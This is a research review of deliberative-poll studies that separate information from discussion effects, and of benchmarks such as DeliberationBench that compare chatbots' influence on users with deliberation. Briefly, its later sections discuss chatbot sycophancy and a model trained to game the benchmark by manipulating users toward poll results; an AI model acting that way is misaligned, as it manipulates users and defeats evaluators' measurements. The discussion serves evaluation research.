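Transcripts can show what before-and-after surveys miss, such as an unanswered objection or a vote taken instead of a discussion. But few studies connect what people said to how their opinions changed, and those cover only some formats.

| Format | Evidence on the discussion | Link to opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Gerber and colleagues on EuroPolis, Baccaro and colleagues on students | Yes |
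| Live voice | Westwood | Yes, for individuals |
| Video with automated moderation | Goyal and colleagues | Yes, for rooms |
| Live text chat | Stromer-Galley and colleagues, Vuk and colleagues | No |
| Message boards | Comparisons in Davies and Chandler's review | No |

Video discussion with human moderators is a notable gap in the evidence, since many organisers use it. In *The Effectiveness of Adaptations for Online Remote Public Deliberation Across Three Continents*, Marten, Bampton and colleagues assessed Zoom discussions about mental health data among 143 young people in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They looked at equal participation, respect, concern for society and reasoned justification, partly through an exit survey, and judged the quality to be broadly high. They suggest that it may be similar to the quality of in-person discussions, but they had no in-person groups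 to compare.

Their sessions also show why transcripts from different formats are hard to compare. Connection problems affected all eight sessions held only for South Africans, and some participants sent their comments by WhatsApp when they lost the call. Others replied with a thumbs-up or typed in the chat, whereas people in a room nod or frown. A transcript of the speech alone would omit all of these responses and could make an attentive group look inattentive.

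## Experiments that separate information from discussion

Nearly every deliberation gives people information and has them discuss it, so surveys before and after measure the combined effect. If the information causes most of the opinion change, people should reach much the same views wherever and whenever they talk. But if people change their minds mainly because of what other participants say, a message board or a session alone with an AI may be a poor substitute for an in-person group.

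### Why the two effects don't simply add up

Some people get neither information nor discussion, some get one of them and some get both. Let $Y$ be the average change in opinion in each case, with the first subscript showing whether people had information (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the second whether they had a discussion. The effect of having both is then

$$Y_{11} - Y_{00} = (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00})$$

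The last bracket is the interaction, or the extra change that comes from combining information and discussion. It could be large, since it is hard to discuss a tax without knowing how it works, and a booklet may make more sense after people have argued about the tax.

Suppose opinions move by 0.2 points with information alone, 0.1 with discussion alone, 0.8 with both and not at all with neither. Adding discussion to information then produces 0.6 of the 0.8 points, but adding information to discussion produces 0.7. Researchers using the same correct numbers could therefore attribute most of the change to either discussion or information, depending on which they treat as added second.

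Few experiments include all four cases. Maier and Bächtiger (2024) compared three groups in an online experiment about voting rights for non-citizens in Germany. One received no treatment, another received information, and the third received information and responded to a set of arguments. Responding to the arguments clarified people's opinions but did not change them. It also led people to give a wider range of arguments and to connect different points of view better.

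Nobody in the third group talked to anyone else, so the experiment tested reflection rather than discussion. A follow-up with British participants covers all four cases by adding live text chat and groups that chat or respond to arguments without first receiving the information.

### Surveys between the evidence and the discussion

A simpler approach is to survey participants halfway through. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) uses this approach to study a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia. Twelve local people spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial dirt road through rainforest. According to *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005), the jurors visited the road on the first day, questioned witnesses on the next two, and discussed the evidence and wrote a report on the last. They filled in surveys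 at the start, after the last witness and at the end.

The number of jurors who ranked closing the road first among five options rose from two at the start to seven at the end, while the number who ranked it last fell from seven to zero. Goodin and Niemeyer found that attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion.

The information phase also came first and lasted three times as long. According to *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021), Goodin and Niemeyer reject this as the explanation because the changes were not in proportion to the time spent. But the jurors also talked to each other a lot during the information phase. They had sessions to themselves on both witness days and conferred for up to 20 minutes before questioning each witness. With twelve people and no control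 group, the study can't separate the effect of the witnesses from the effect of these conversations.

A delay on the first day may also have affected the result. The jurors' bus fell behind schedule and turned back before it reached the communities that use the road. Instead, the jurors got out on the road's steepest stretch, surrounded by forest. Niemeyer and Blamey think that this made the jurors more aware of the environment, and that meeting the residents might have strengthened the case for keeping the road open. An online jury would have missed this experience, although the experience has nothing to do with how people discuss an issue.

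Thompson and colleagues repeated the exercise with three Scottish juries on windfarms, totalling 47 people. Each jury heard witnesses on one Saturday and deliberated on another, two or three weeks later. The table shows how average opinion changed in each phase. A minus sign means jurors became less favourable to windfarms, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Opinion scale | Hearing witnesses | Break | Deliberation |
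|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | −3.11* | −0.02 | −0.81 |
| Windfarms in the local area (−14 to 14) | −2.36* | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| Windfarm planning (−14 to 14) | −2.23* | −0.22 | −0.49 |

Most of the change happened on the first day, when the jurors heard the witnesses. During the break, they had a handbook and written answers to their remaining questions, but average opinion hardly changed. Here too, jurors worked in groups to choose their questions for the witnesses, so the first day included some discussion as well as information.

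The same evidence also had very different effects in different towns. In Helensburgh, where a developer was planning a windfarm, support for wind power fell by 7.00 points on the day of the witnesses. In Aberfeldy, which already had a large windfarm nearby, it fell by only 1.06. The effect of the evidence must have depended on something else, such as what jurors had at stake locally or what they said to one another. With 14 jurors in one town and 18 in the other, a few outspoken people could have caused much of the difference.

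Thompson and colleagues cite research on Canadian citizens' assemblies that held discussions both before and after an information phase. The information phase had the most influence on attitudes, so its effect does not seem to be due only to coming before discussion.

### Sending people the information without the meeting

*Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion by comparing separate groups. In 2011, 100 people attended a pilot citizens' assembly in Ireland, which included a session on how the country should close its budget deficit. The researchers sent the briefing papers for that session to another 250 people and interviewed 101 of them again. They also interviewed a control group twice without sending it anything.

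Among those who attended the assembly, opposition to a property tax fell from 58 to 40 per cent, and support for water charges rose from 62 to almost 85 per cent. Neither changed significantly among people who only received the papers. Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49 to 91 per cent among those who attended, but went from 53 to 49 per cent among those who only received the papers.

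The gap was smaller on public spending. Support for cuts rose by 8 points among those who attended and by 5 points in each of the other two groups, so the assembly may have added only 3 points.

O'Malley and colleagues conclude that deliberation matters more than information. The version published in 2020, *Does talking matter?*, describes the results more cautiously as evidence of "a separate deliberation effect". There are several reasons for caution:

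- **Who took part:** the information-only group were people who had shown interest but could not commit to attending. They were less interested in politics to begin with, at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 7 compared with 5.2 for those who attended.
- **Whether they read the papers:** the researchers think it likely that people read what they received, but did not check.
- **Live experts:** people at the assembly also heard two experts present their arguments and could ask them questions.
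- **Individual changes:** gross change was higher at the assembly on seven of eight questions, but significantly so on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of student fees.

The two opposing experts agreed on both of those subjects, so the clearest evidence for the effect of discussion may partly reflect the effect of hearing them agree.

### Changing the order of two topics

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, studied parts of a Deliberative Poll separately while still giving every participant the full event. In March 2002, 132 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend on two issues: whether to expand flights from the local airport, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses.

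The researchers randomly chose eight of the sixteen small groups to start with the airport, while the other eight started with tax sharing. Everyone took the survey again after the first session. By then, all participants had received the same briefing materials and had the same weeks to prepare, but each had deliberated on only one issue. Comparing the two halves therefore shows the effect of the session itself. The table gives the changes up to that point, on scales from −1 to 1.

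| Opinion | Groups that had deliberated on the issue | Groups that had not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compulsory tax sharing over local control | +0.313 | −0.012 | +0.325 |
| Non-compulsory over compulsory tax sharing | +0.085 | +0.039 | +0.046 |
| Expanding flights over ending them | −0.168 | −0.085 | −0.083 |

Only the difference on tax sharing versus local control was statistically significant, but it was large. (The paper's text swaps the two halves' figures here, but its table is clear.) When the groups switched topics, those that had started with the airport moved 0.318 points towards tax sharing, almost exactly as far as the others had moved earlier.

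Farrar and colleagues suggest that the session had less effect on opinions about the airport because people had already thought about the issue. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport's expansion and only seven that mentioned tax sharing. Their explanation is plausible, but the data are also consistent with a larger effect on airport opinions. A 95 per cent interval for that effect, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 0.27 points to a rise of 0.11. The difference between the session's effects on the two issues is only about two standard errors.

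The session also gave people's preferences more structure. Tax sharing had four options, which ran from full local control to compulsory sharing. A person's ranking fits this line if they like options less the further they are from their favourite. Farrar and colleagues calculated

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $m$ is the largest number whose rankings all fit a single line. If everyone's rankings fit, majority votes can't go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In the groups that started with tax sharing, $S$ rose from 0.47 to 0.78 during the first stage, compared with a rise from 0.56 to 0.63 in the others. Deliberation can thus make a group's collective preference clearer even if people still disagree about which option is best.

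However, each session combined small-group discussion with a panel of experts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of information and discussion. The groups that started with tax sharing improved by 40 percentage points on two factual questions about it, while the other groups improved by 6. People in the groups that started with tax sharing may have changed their minds because of what they learned from the panel, what they heard in their groups, or both.

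### Nesta's changes to the evidence

Nesta left the live expert out of half of its workshops on AI in public services and kept everything else the same. Attitudes shifted by about 0.39 points with or without the expert.

Expert information may still have had an effect, because everyone watched nine short animated videos that Nesta had made with experts after researching what participants would want to ask. Nesta suggests that the videos had already answered many of their questions. The result is evidence that recorded experts can replace live ones, at least for one expert on one topic. But the trial could have missed a sizeable effect of the live expert, just as it could have missed one of format.

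Nesta also tracked opinions during a deliberation on how to fund political parties, described in *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?* Seventy-two people from across the United Kingdom each divided 10 points among six possible reforms three times: after learning how the current system works, after watching expert videos and discussing the options, and after learning how Ireland, South Australia and the United States fund their parties.

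Participants gave more public funding an average of 1.3 of their 10 points in the first vote, 1.4 in the second and 2.2 in the third. Nesta attributes almost all of the increase to the foreign examples. South Australia, which bans private donations, made public funding seem feasible, and participants saw the American system as a warning.

Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the exercise did not control for order. The examples might have had less effect on people who had not just discussed the options, or the discussion might have had a delayed effect. The second stage combined videos with discussion, so its one-point rise could be the net result of two larger effects in opposite directions. Nesta also highlights the option that moved most out of six, so chance is more likely to have contributed to the size of the jump. Showing the examples first to a randomly chosen half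 of the groups would have tested the conclusion.

### Can these results be reconciled?

Studies that attribute opinion change to information and those that attribute it to discussion conflict less than they seem to, because "information" means different things in each. In Queensland and Scotland, participants questioned witnesses face to face and had time to confer, while in Ireland they had papers to read at home. In New Haven, where people had only the booklet and their own conversations, their views on local control of taxes did not change at all. The Scottish jurors' average views also barely changed while they had only reading material.

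The evidence suggests that reading at home often does little to change opinions, while an event with both experts and discussion can change them a lot. A Danish Deliberative Poll on the euro is an exception. O'Malley and colleagues report that opinions changed more between recruitment and a survey taken after the briefing materials arrived than they did over the weekend event. But the poll had no control group, and the survey method differed between stages.

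There is also good evidence that participants influence one another. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) studies a large experiment that randomly assigned people to discussion tables. In Thompson and colleagues' summary, arguments influenced participants' opinions, rather than polarisation along ideological lines. This fits the link between justified statements and opinion change in Westwood's transcripts. Random seating also makes it less likely that people had chosen to talk to those who already agreed with them.

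The Finnish trial also suggests that written information isn't the only thing that matters. Everyone had the same booklet, but opinions changed more in the hotel than on Zoom.

### What this means for low-cost formats

If well-presented evidence causes most of the opinion change, organisers could save a lot of money by showing people videos at home, checking that they had watched them, and surveying them afterwards, without bringing anyone together. An asynchronous forum would also work as long as people used the material, but most of those who posted in the large British forum did not.

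The people who choose the evidence would then have even more influence over the result. In the party funding exercise, choosing three other countries might have led to a different recommendation. Organisers who rely on videos should therefore test several balanced versions to see whether they move opinions in the same direction.

If participants' arguments cause most of the opinion change, cheap formats need to keep people talking to one another. Small video groups do this, but private sessions with an AI and open forums where most people never post do not. Organisers would also need many groups, because the result in each would depend on who happened to be in it.

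People may also think harder about evidence when they expect to discuss it. Thompson and colleagues note that the Queensland jurors listened to the witnesses knowing they would later have to defend their views to the others. Goodin and Niemeyer thought this partly explained the early changes. If expecting a discussion does have this effect, removing the discussion would weaken the effect of the videos too, while a short video call at the end might preserve much of the benefit of a longer meeting.

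## Deliberated opinion as a reference for AI models

Judging AI models against deliberated opinion would require results on many issues, so the cheaper formats are tempting. Whether those formats are good enough depends on whether researchers want to compare a model's own answers with the views people held after deliberating, or the model's influence on its users with the influence of deliberation on participants.

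Suppose average support for a wealth tax rises from 5 to 6 on a 0 to 10 scale during a Deliberative Poll. Researchers can compare a model's own rating of the tax with the final average of 6, or compare its influence on users with the one-point rise. Its influence matches the poll if people who discuss the tax with it also become more favourable. A model could match the poll on one measure but not the other, for instance by rating the tax at 6 but making its users less supportive.

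### Comparing a model's answers with considered views

Little research directly uses deliberated opinion as a reference for AI models. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes the closest study, by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025). They gave 54 models the surveys from 24 citizens' assemblies and similar events, and compared the answers with those of 526 people who had deliberated.

They did not simply compare support for each policy. They used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policies:

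$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)|$$

Here $C_i$ is person $i$'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ is their ranking of the policies, $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two people's answers, and the average is over all pairs of people. If the correlation is 0.7 on considerations and 0.3 on policies for every pair, the index is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

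People scored 0.34 on average and models scored 0.18, so the models linked reasons to policies differently from the people who had deliberated. The lower score does not mean the models reached worse conclusions. The models answered without seeing the deliberations, so the study compared people's considered views with the models' first answers.

In most other research, models play members of the public. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) created 526 personas from the participants in the 2019 America in One Room poll, using 13 attributes such as party, age and income. Five models answered questions from the poll as these personas, before and after reading balanced briefing material. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions and the other four models answered 20, and three of those four played only 100 personas. The table shows how hostility towards the opposing party changed, on a scale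 from 0 to 10.

| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People in the poll | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among people who spent a weekend deliberating. Subtracting that change, as with a control group, leaves a briefing effect of −0.61 for Gemini and +1.25 for GPT-5.1. Much of Gemini's apparent open-mindedness therefore did not come from the arguments. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models only read the material, while the people also talked to each other and questioned experts.

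The problem persists in newer models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, against a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 agents for each model from real respondents' records. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

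Among the real participants who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after the information stage and 59.2 per cent after the discussions. The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model, but with all six models a majority of agents opposed finishing the reactors after the debates. Agents that never saw one another's arguments ended within 9 percentage points of those that debated, so the debates seem to have had little effect on the overall result. All six models correctly named the real panel's recommendation when Jang and colleagues asked them directly, but knowing the outcome evidently didn't enable them to reproduce how the panel reached it.

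Simulated groups also lack variety of opinion. Flechtner ran discussions among five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. On average, two agents' survey answers were about a third as far apart as those of two human participants. People's answers drew closer together during deliberation, while the agents' answers moved slightly further apart. Giving agents personas based on real clusters of opinion produced more variety than in the human groups, but did not improve the Deliberative Reason Index.

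The variety of human opinion complicates any comparison between a model's answers and people's. *Justice After Identity* (2026), an essay on language models and moral judgment, warns that one moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. If half the participants in a poll rate a proposal at 2 and half at 10, a model that answers 6 matches the average but agrees with nobody. Researchers should compare models with the whole distribution of answers, or check whether a model can fairly describe each cluster's view.

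A direct test would be to give a model the poll's briefing material, ask for its own position without assigning it a persona, and see where its answer falls among the participants' final answers. No large published study seems to have done this.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench*, by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, measured whether talking to a chatbot shifted people's opinions in the same way as deliberation had. It used 65 proposals from four Deliberative Polls in the United States.

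| Poll | Format | US participants | Subjects | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | In person | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| Climate and Energy, 2021 | Online | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources | 12 |
| Democratic Reform, 2022 | Online | 582 | Ranked-choice voting and voting rules | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | Online | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave | 36 |

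(The paper's own table of topics adds up to 63 proposals, but its full list contains 65.)

The standard combines one in-person poll with three online ones, and only 9 of the 65 proposals come from the in-person poll. More than half come from a Meta-commissioned forum about chatbots, and Meta also made one of the models in the experiment.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, chatted by text with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, and the rest formed a control group that talked about travel. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone. In discussions of the assigned topics, participants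 sent an average of 6.6 messages over an average of 10 minutes.

Average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. The association was significant for the proposals from the three America in One Room polls (p = 0.02) and for those from Meta's forum (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association for either set, which suggests that discussing the topic caused the similarity. However, the control group was only a third as large, so its average shifts were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

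A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts. If a chatbot moved people ten times as far as deliberation on every proposal, the correlation would still be perfect. A test for excessive influence must also compare the sizes. Individual ratings changed in either direction by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 on Meta's, but some of that is the usual inconsistency in people's answers from one survey to the next.

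The chats increased the standard deviation of opinions by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on Meta's, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly in the chats.

The researchers suggest that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, might explain this. If a chatbot encourages both a supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax, their opinions move apart and the average stays the same. It is not clear that the chats caused the wider spread, because the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). A wider spread is also not always a bad sign, since opinions moved apart on many questions in Meta's 2022 deliberative forum.

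The six models had similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that a model's influence on a user should resemble the influence a Deliberative Poll would have had on the same person. The experiment tests a weaker claim, about average shifts in two different groups of people. The correlation held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion, which brings the evidence somewhat closer to the claim about individuals.

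Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to screen new models with simulated users and run an experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. This would make frequent testing affordable. However, the simulated participants in the American and Korean studies did not change their opinions as real ones had, so the screening could miss harmful influence. The researchers intend to validate the simulation against experiments with people first.

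### How noise limits the agreement a model can show

Even if a chatbot influenced people exactly as deliberation does, the measured correlation would be less than 1, because researchers estimate both sets of shifts from limited samples. The standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_P \times R_M}$$

where $R_P$ is the reliability of the poll's results and $R_M$ is the reliability of the measurements of the model's influence. Reliability is the share of the variation between proposals that reflects real differences:

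$$R = \frac{\text{variance of true shifts}}{\text{variance of true shifts} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

If the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, a perfect match would appear as a correlation of √0.48, or about 0.69.

Figures like these are realistic. *DeliberationBench* had about 255 people discussing each topic. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across proposals and individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the error variance is 2.5²/255, or about 0.025, and the reliability is about 0.79.

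A poll with 400 people would have a sampling error variance of only 0.016. But the result might also have differed with other experts, moderators or small groups. If such differences between events have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, they add 0.04 to the error variance, and the poll's reliability falls to 0.62.

Nobody knows how large these differences between events are. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume another random sample would not have changed its views very differently. To test this properly, researchers would have to run the same poll several times. Comparing two halves of one poll would not be enough, because both halves heard the same experts.

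The next table uses the same assumptions to show the highest correlation that a perfect match could be expected to produce.

| Measurement of influence | One poll | Average of four repeated polls |
|---|---|---|
| All six models combined, 255 people per topic | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| One model, 43 people per topic | 0.49 | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.45 for a single model could therefore be close to the best possible result. A developer who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that the model's influence differed greatly from that of deliberation.

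Researchers can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.6 for the poll and 0.8 for the chats, an observed correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.72. If the poll's reliability is instead 0.9, the corrected figure is only 0.59, so a correction based on a guess could be misleading. The correction also works only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people misread a badly worded proposal in the first survey and understood it in the second, the poll and the chats would both show a false shift in the same direction, which would inflate the correlation.

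Mixing formats in the standard can lower a chatbot's correlation with it, even without sampling error. In the Finnish trial, opinions shifted about half as far with automated moderation as in person. Suppose in-person deliberation would shift opinion on four proposals by 1, 2, 1 and 2 points. At that ratio, a standard that takes the first two shifts from an in-person poll and the other two from an automated one would record 1, 2, 0.5 and 1. A chatbot that shifts opinion half as much as in-person deliberation on every proposal would produce 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. These shifts would correlate perfectly with the in-person shifts but only at 0.69 with the mixed standard.

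*DeliberationBench* analyses Meta's proposals separately but groups the other 29, which come from the in-person poll and two online ones. The in-person poll supplied all the proposals on taxes and benefits and no others, so the data cannot show whether a difference is due to the format or the subject.

### What a reference standard needs

A good reference standard should meet five requirements. Participants should be informed, hear opposing reasons, and represent the population. Their conclusions should be reasonably stable over time and not depend heavily on the format. The table applies these requirements to four formats, using the evidence from earlier sections.

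| Requirement | In person | Video with human moderators | Video with automated moderation | Asynchronous text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed participants | Good | Good | Good, with slightly smaller gains in Finland | Poor if reading is optional |
| Opposing reasons | Good | Probably good, but few transcripts | Good on screen, less certain in the discussion | Uneven |
| Representative sample | Fair | Fair, with more drop-out | Fair, with more drop-out | Poor where few people post |
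| Stability over time | Considerable reversal after ten months | Unknown | Little published evidence on policy opinions | Unknown |
| Agreement with in-person results | – | Same direction, about two-thirds of the shift | Same direction, about half of the shift | Not properly tested |

Asynchronous text does worst at ensuring that participants are informed, but a forum could require them to read the background material and pass a short quiz before posting.

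The Stanford platform shows arguments on screen, so even a one-sided group can see opposing arguments, but reading an argument is different from hearing someone defend it. In any format, organisers could check whether participants had encountered opposing arguments by asking them afterwards to state the best one against their own position.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues write in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* that deliberation with a representative sample should show what the whole population would think if it could deliberate under similar conditions. No format achieves a fully representative sample, because participation is voluntary. Even in Finland, only about 8 per cent of the people invited volunteered.

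The organisers also have to decide which population to represent. A model may have users in a hundred countries, while *DeliberationBench* uses data only from Americans.

**Stability over time** matters most when researchers compare a model's answers with participants' deliberated opinions, since participants may later abandon those opinions. It matters less when they compare a chatbot's influence with that of deliberation, because they can measure both shifts immediately. They should still repeat both surveys later, since the chatbot's influence might fade faster or more slowly.

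Herne and Grönlund found that opinions changed in the same direction in all three Finnish formats, but a model's answers would be compared with the groups' final opinions, which can still differ. On the diesel tax, for instance, a model's answer could match the hotel groups' final view and contradict that of the automated groups. In-person deliberation is the safest choice as a reference for AI models, and human-moderated video is a reasonable second.

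Automated video is better suited to comparing influence, as long as researchers mainly want to know whether a model moves opinions in the same direction as deliberation does. It is cheap enough to repeat and to use for many proposals. Researchers should use the same format for every poll in the standard, or run a few polls in two formats to measure the difference. Asynchronous text is not yet good enough for either use, although a private board with a fixed group and compulsory reading might be.

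### Objections to using deliberated opinion

Every format is open to the objection that someone has to choose the briefing material and the experts. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that nobody can do this from a completely neutral position. A biased booklet used in an ordinary poll misleads one government about one decision, whereas bias in a widely used standard could affect how developers judge many models. Organisers can reduce the risk by having opponents on each issue approve the material, publishing it, and testing more than one balanced version. These steps would let outsiders see and measure the bias, though they would not remove it.

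The ideal of deliberation also has roots in Western liberal democracy. *DeliberationBench* notes that people from communitarian or Confucian traditions might not share its view of which influences are desirable. Using polls from other countries would partly address this, and Kroner Dale and colleagues count more than 150 Deliberative Polls in 50 countries. But a poll in Seoul would only show what Koreans conclude after this kind of discussion, not whether they consider open argument between strangers the best way to form an opinion. Researchers could ask participants and the wider public in each country whether they accept the process as a standard for AI.

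Another problem, raised by the political theorist Cristina Lafont, is that people who did not take part may disagree with the participants' new opinions, and so may not feel represented by them. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the results represent what those people would think under good conditions, and that media coverage or mass online deliberation could involve more of them. This reply is weaker when deliberated opinion is the standard for a chatbot, because its users may not know that anyone deliberated. Comparing the direction of a model's influence with a poll's results is easier to defend than expecting the model to hold the participants' opinions.

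Results also go out of date quickly. *DeliberationBench* leaves out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Yet its largest set of proposals, on chatbots, comes from a deliberation in October 2023, when many participants had hardly used one. Kroner Dale and colleagues say the benchmark needs a continual supply of new polls, which they consider feasible with enough funding. This is a strong argument for the cheaper formats, since a slightly less persuasive online poll from this year may be a better guide than an excellent in-person one from 2019.

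A model might also inform people better than a Deliberative Poll does. Moderators of these polls do not correct false statements, so a group may change its mind because of a mistake that a chatbot would have corrected. If the chatbot then moved opinion in the opposite direction, the benchmark would count this against the chatbot. *DeliberationBench* recommends investigating large differences individually, and regards those that would benefit the model's developer as especially concerning. The benchmark could also miss a chatbot that moves people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, which is why Kroner Dale and colleagues want developers to use it alongside tests of accuracy and fairness.

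For similar reasons, the researchers advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern, but they do not consider a correlation of 1 ideal. A model trained to reproduce the polls' results could learn which way opinion moved on each of the 65 proposals and push users in that direction by whatever means worked. It would then get an excellent score through the kind of manipulation that the benchmark should detect. Developers could guard against this by testing models on new polls before the results are published.
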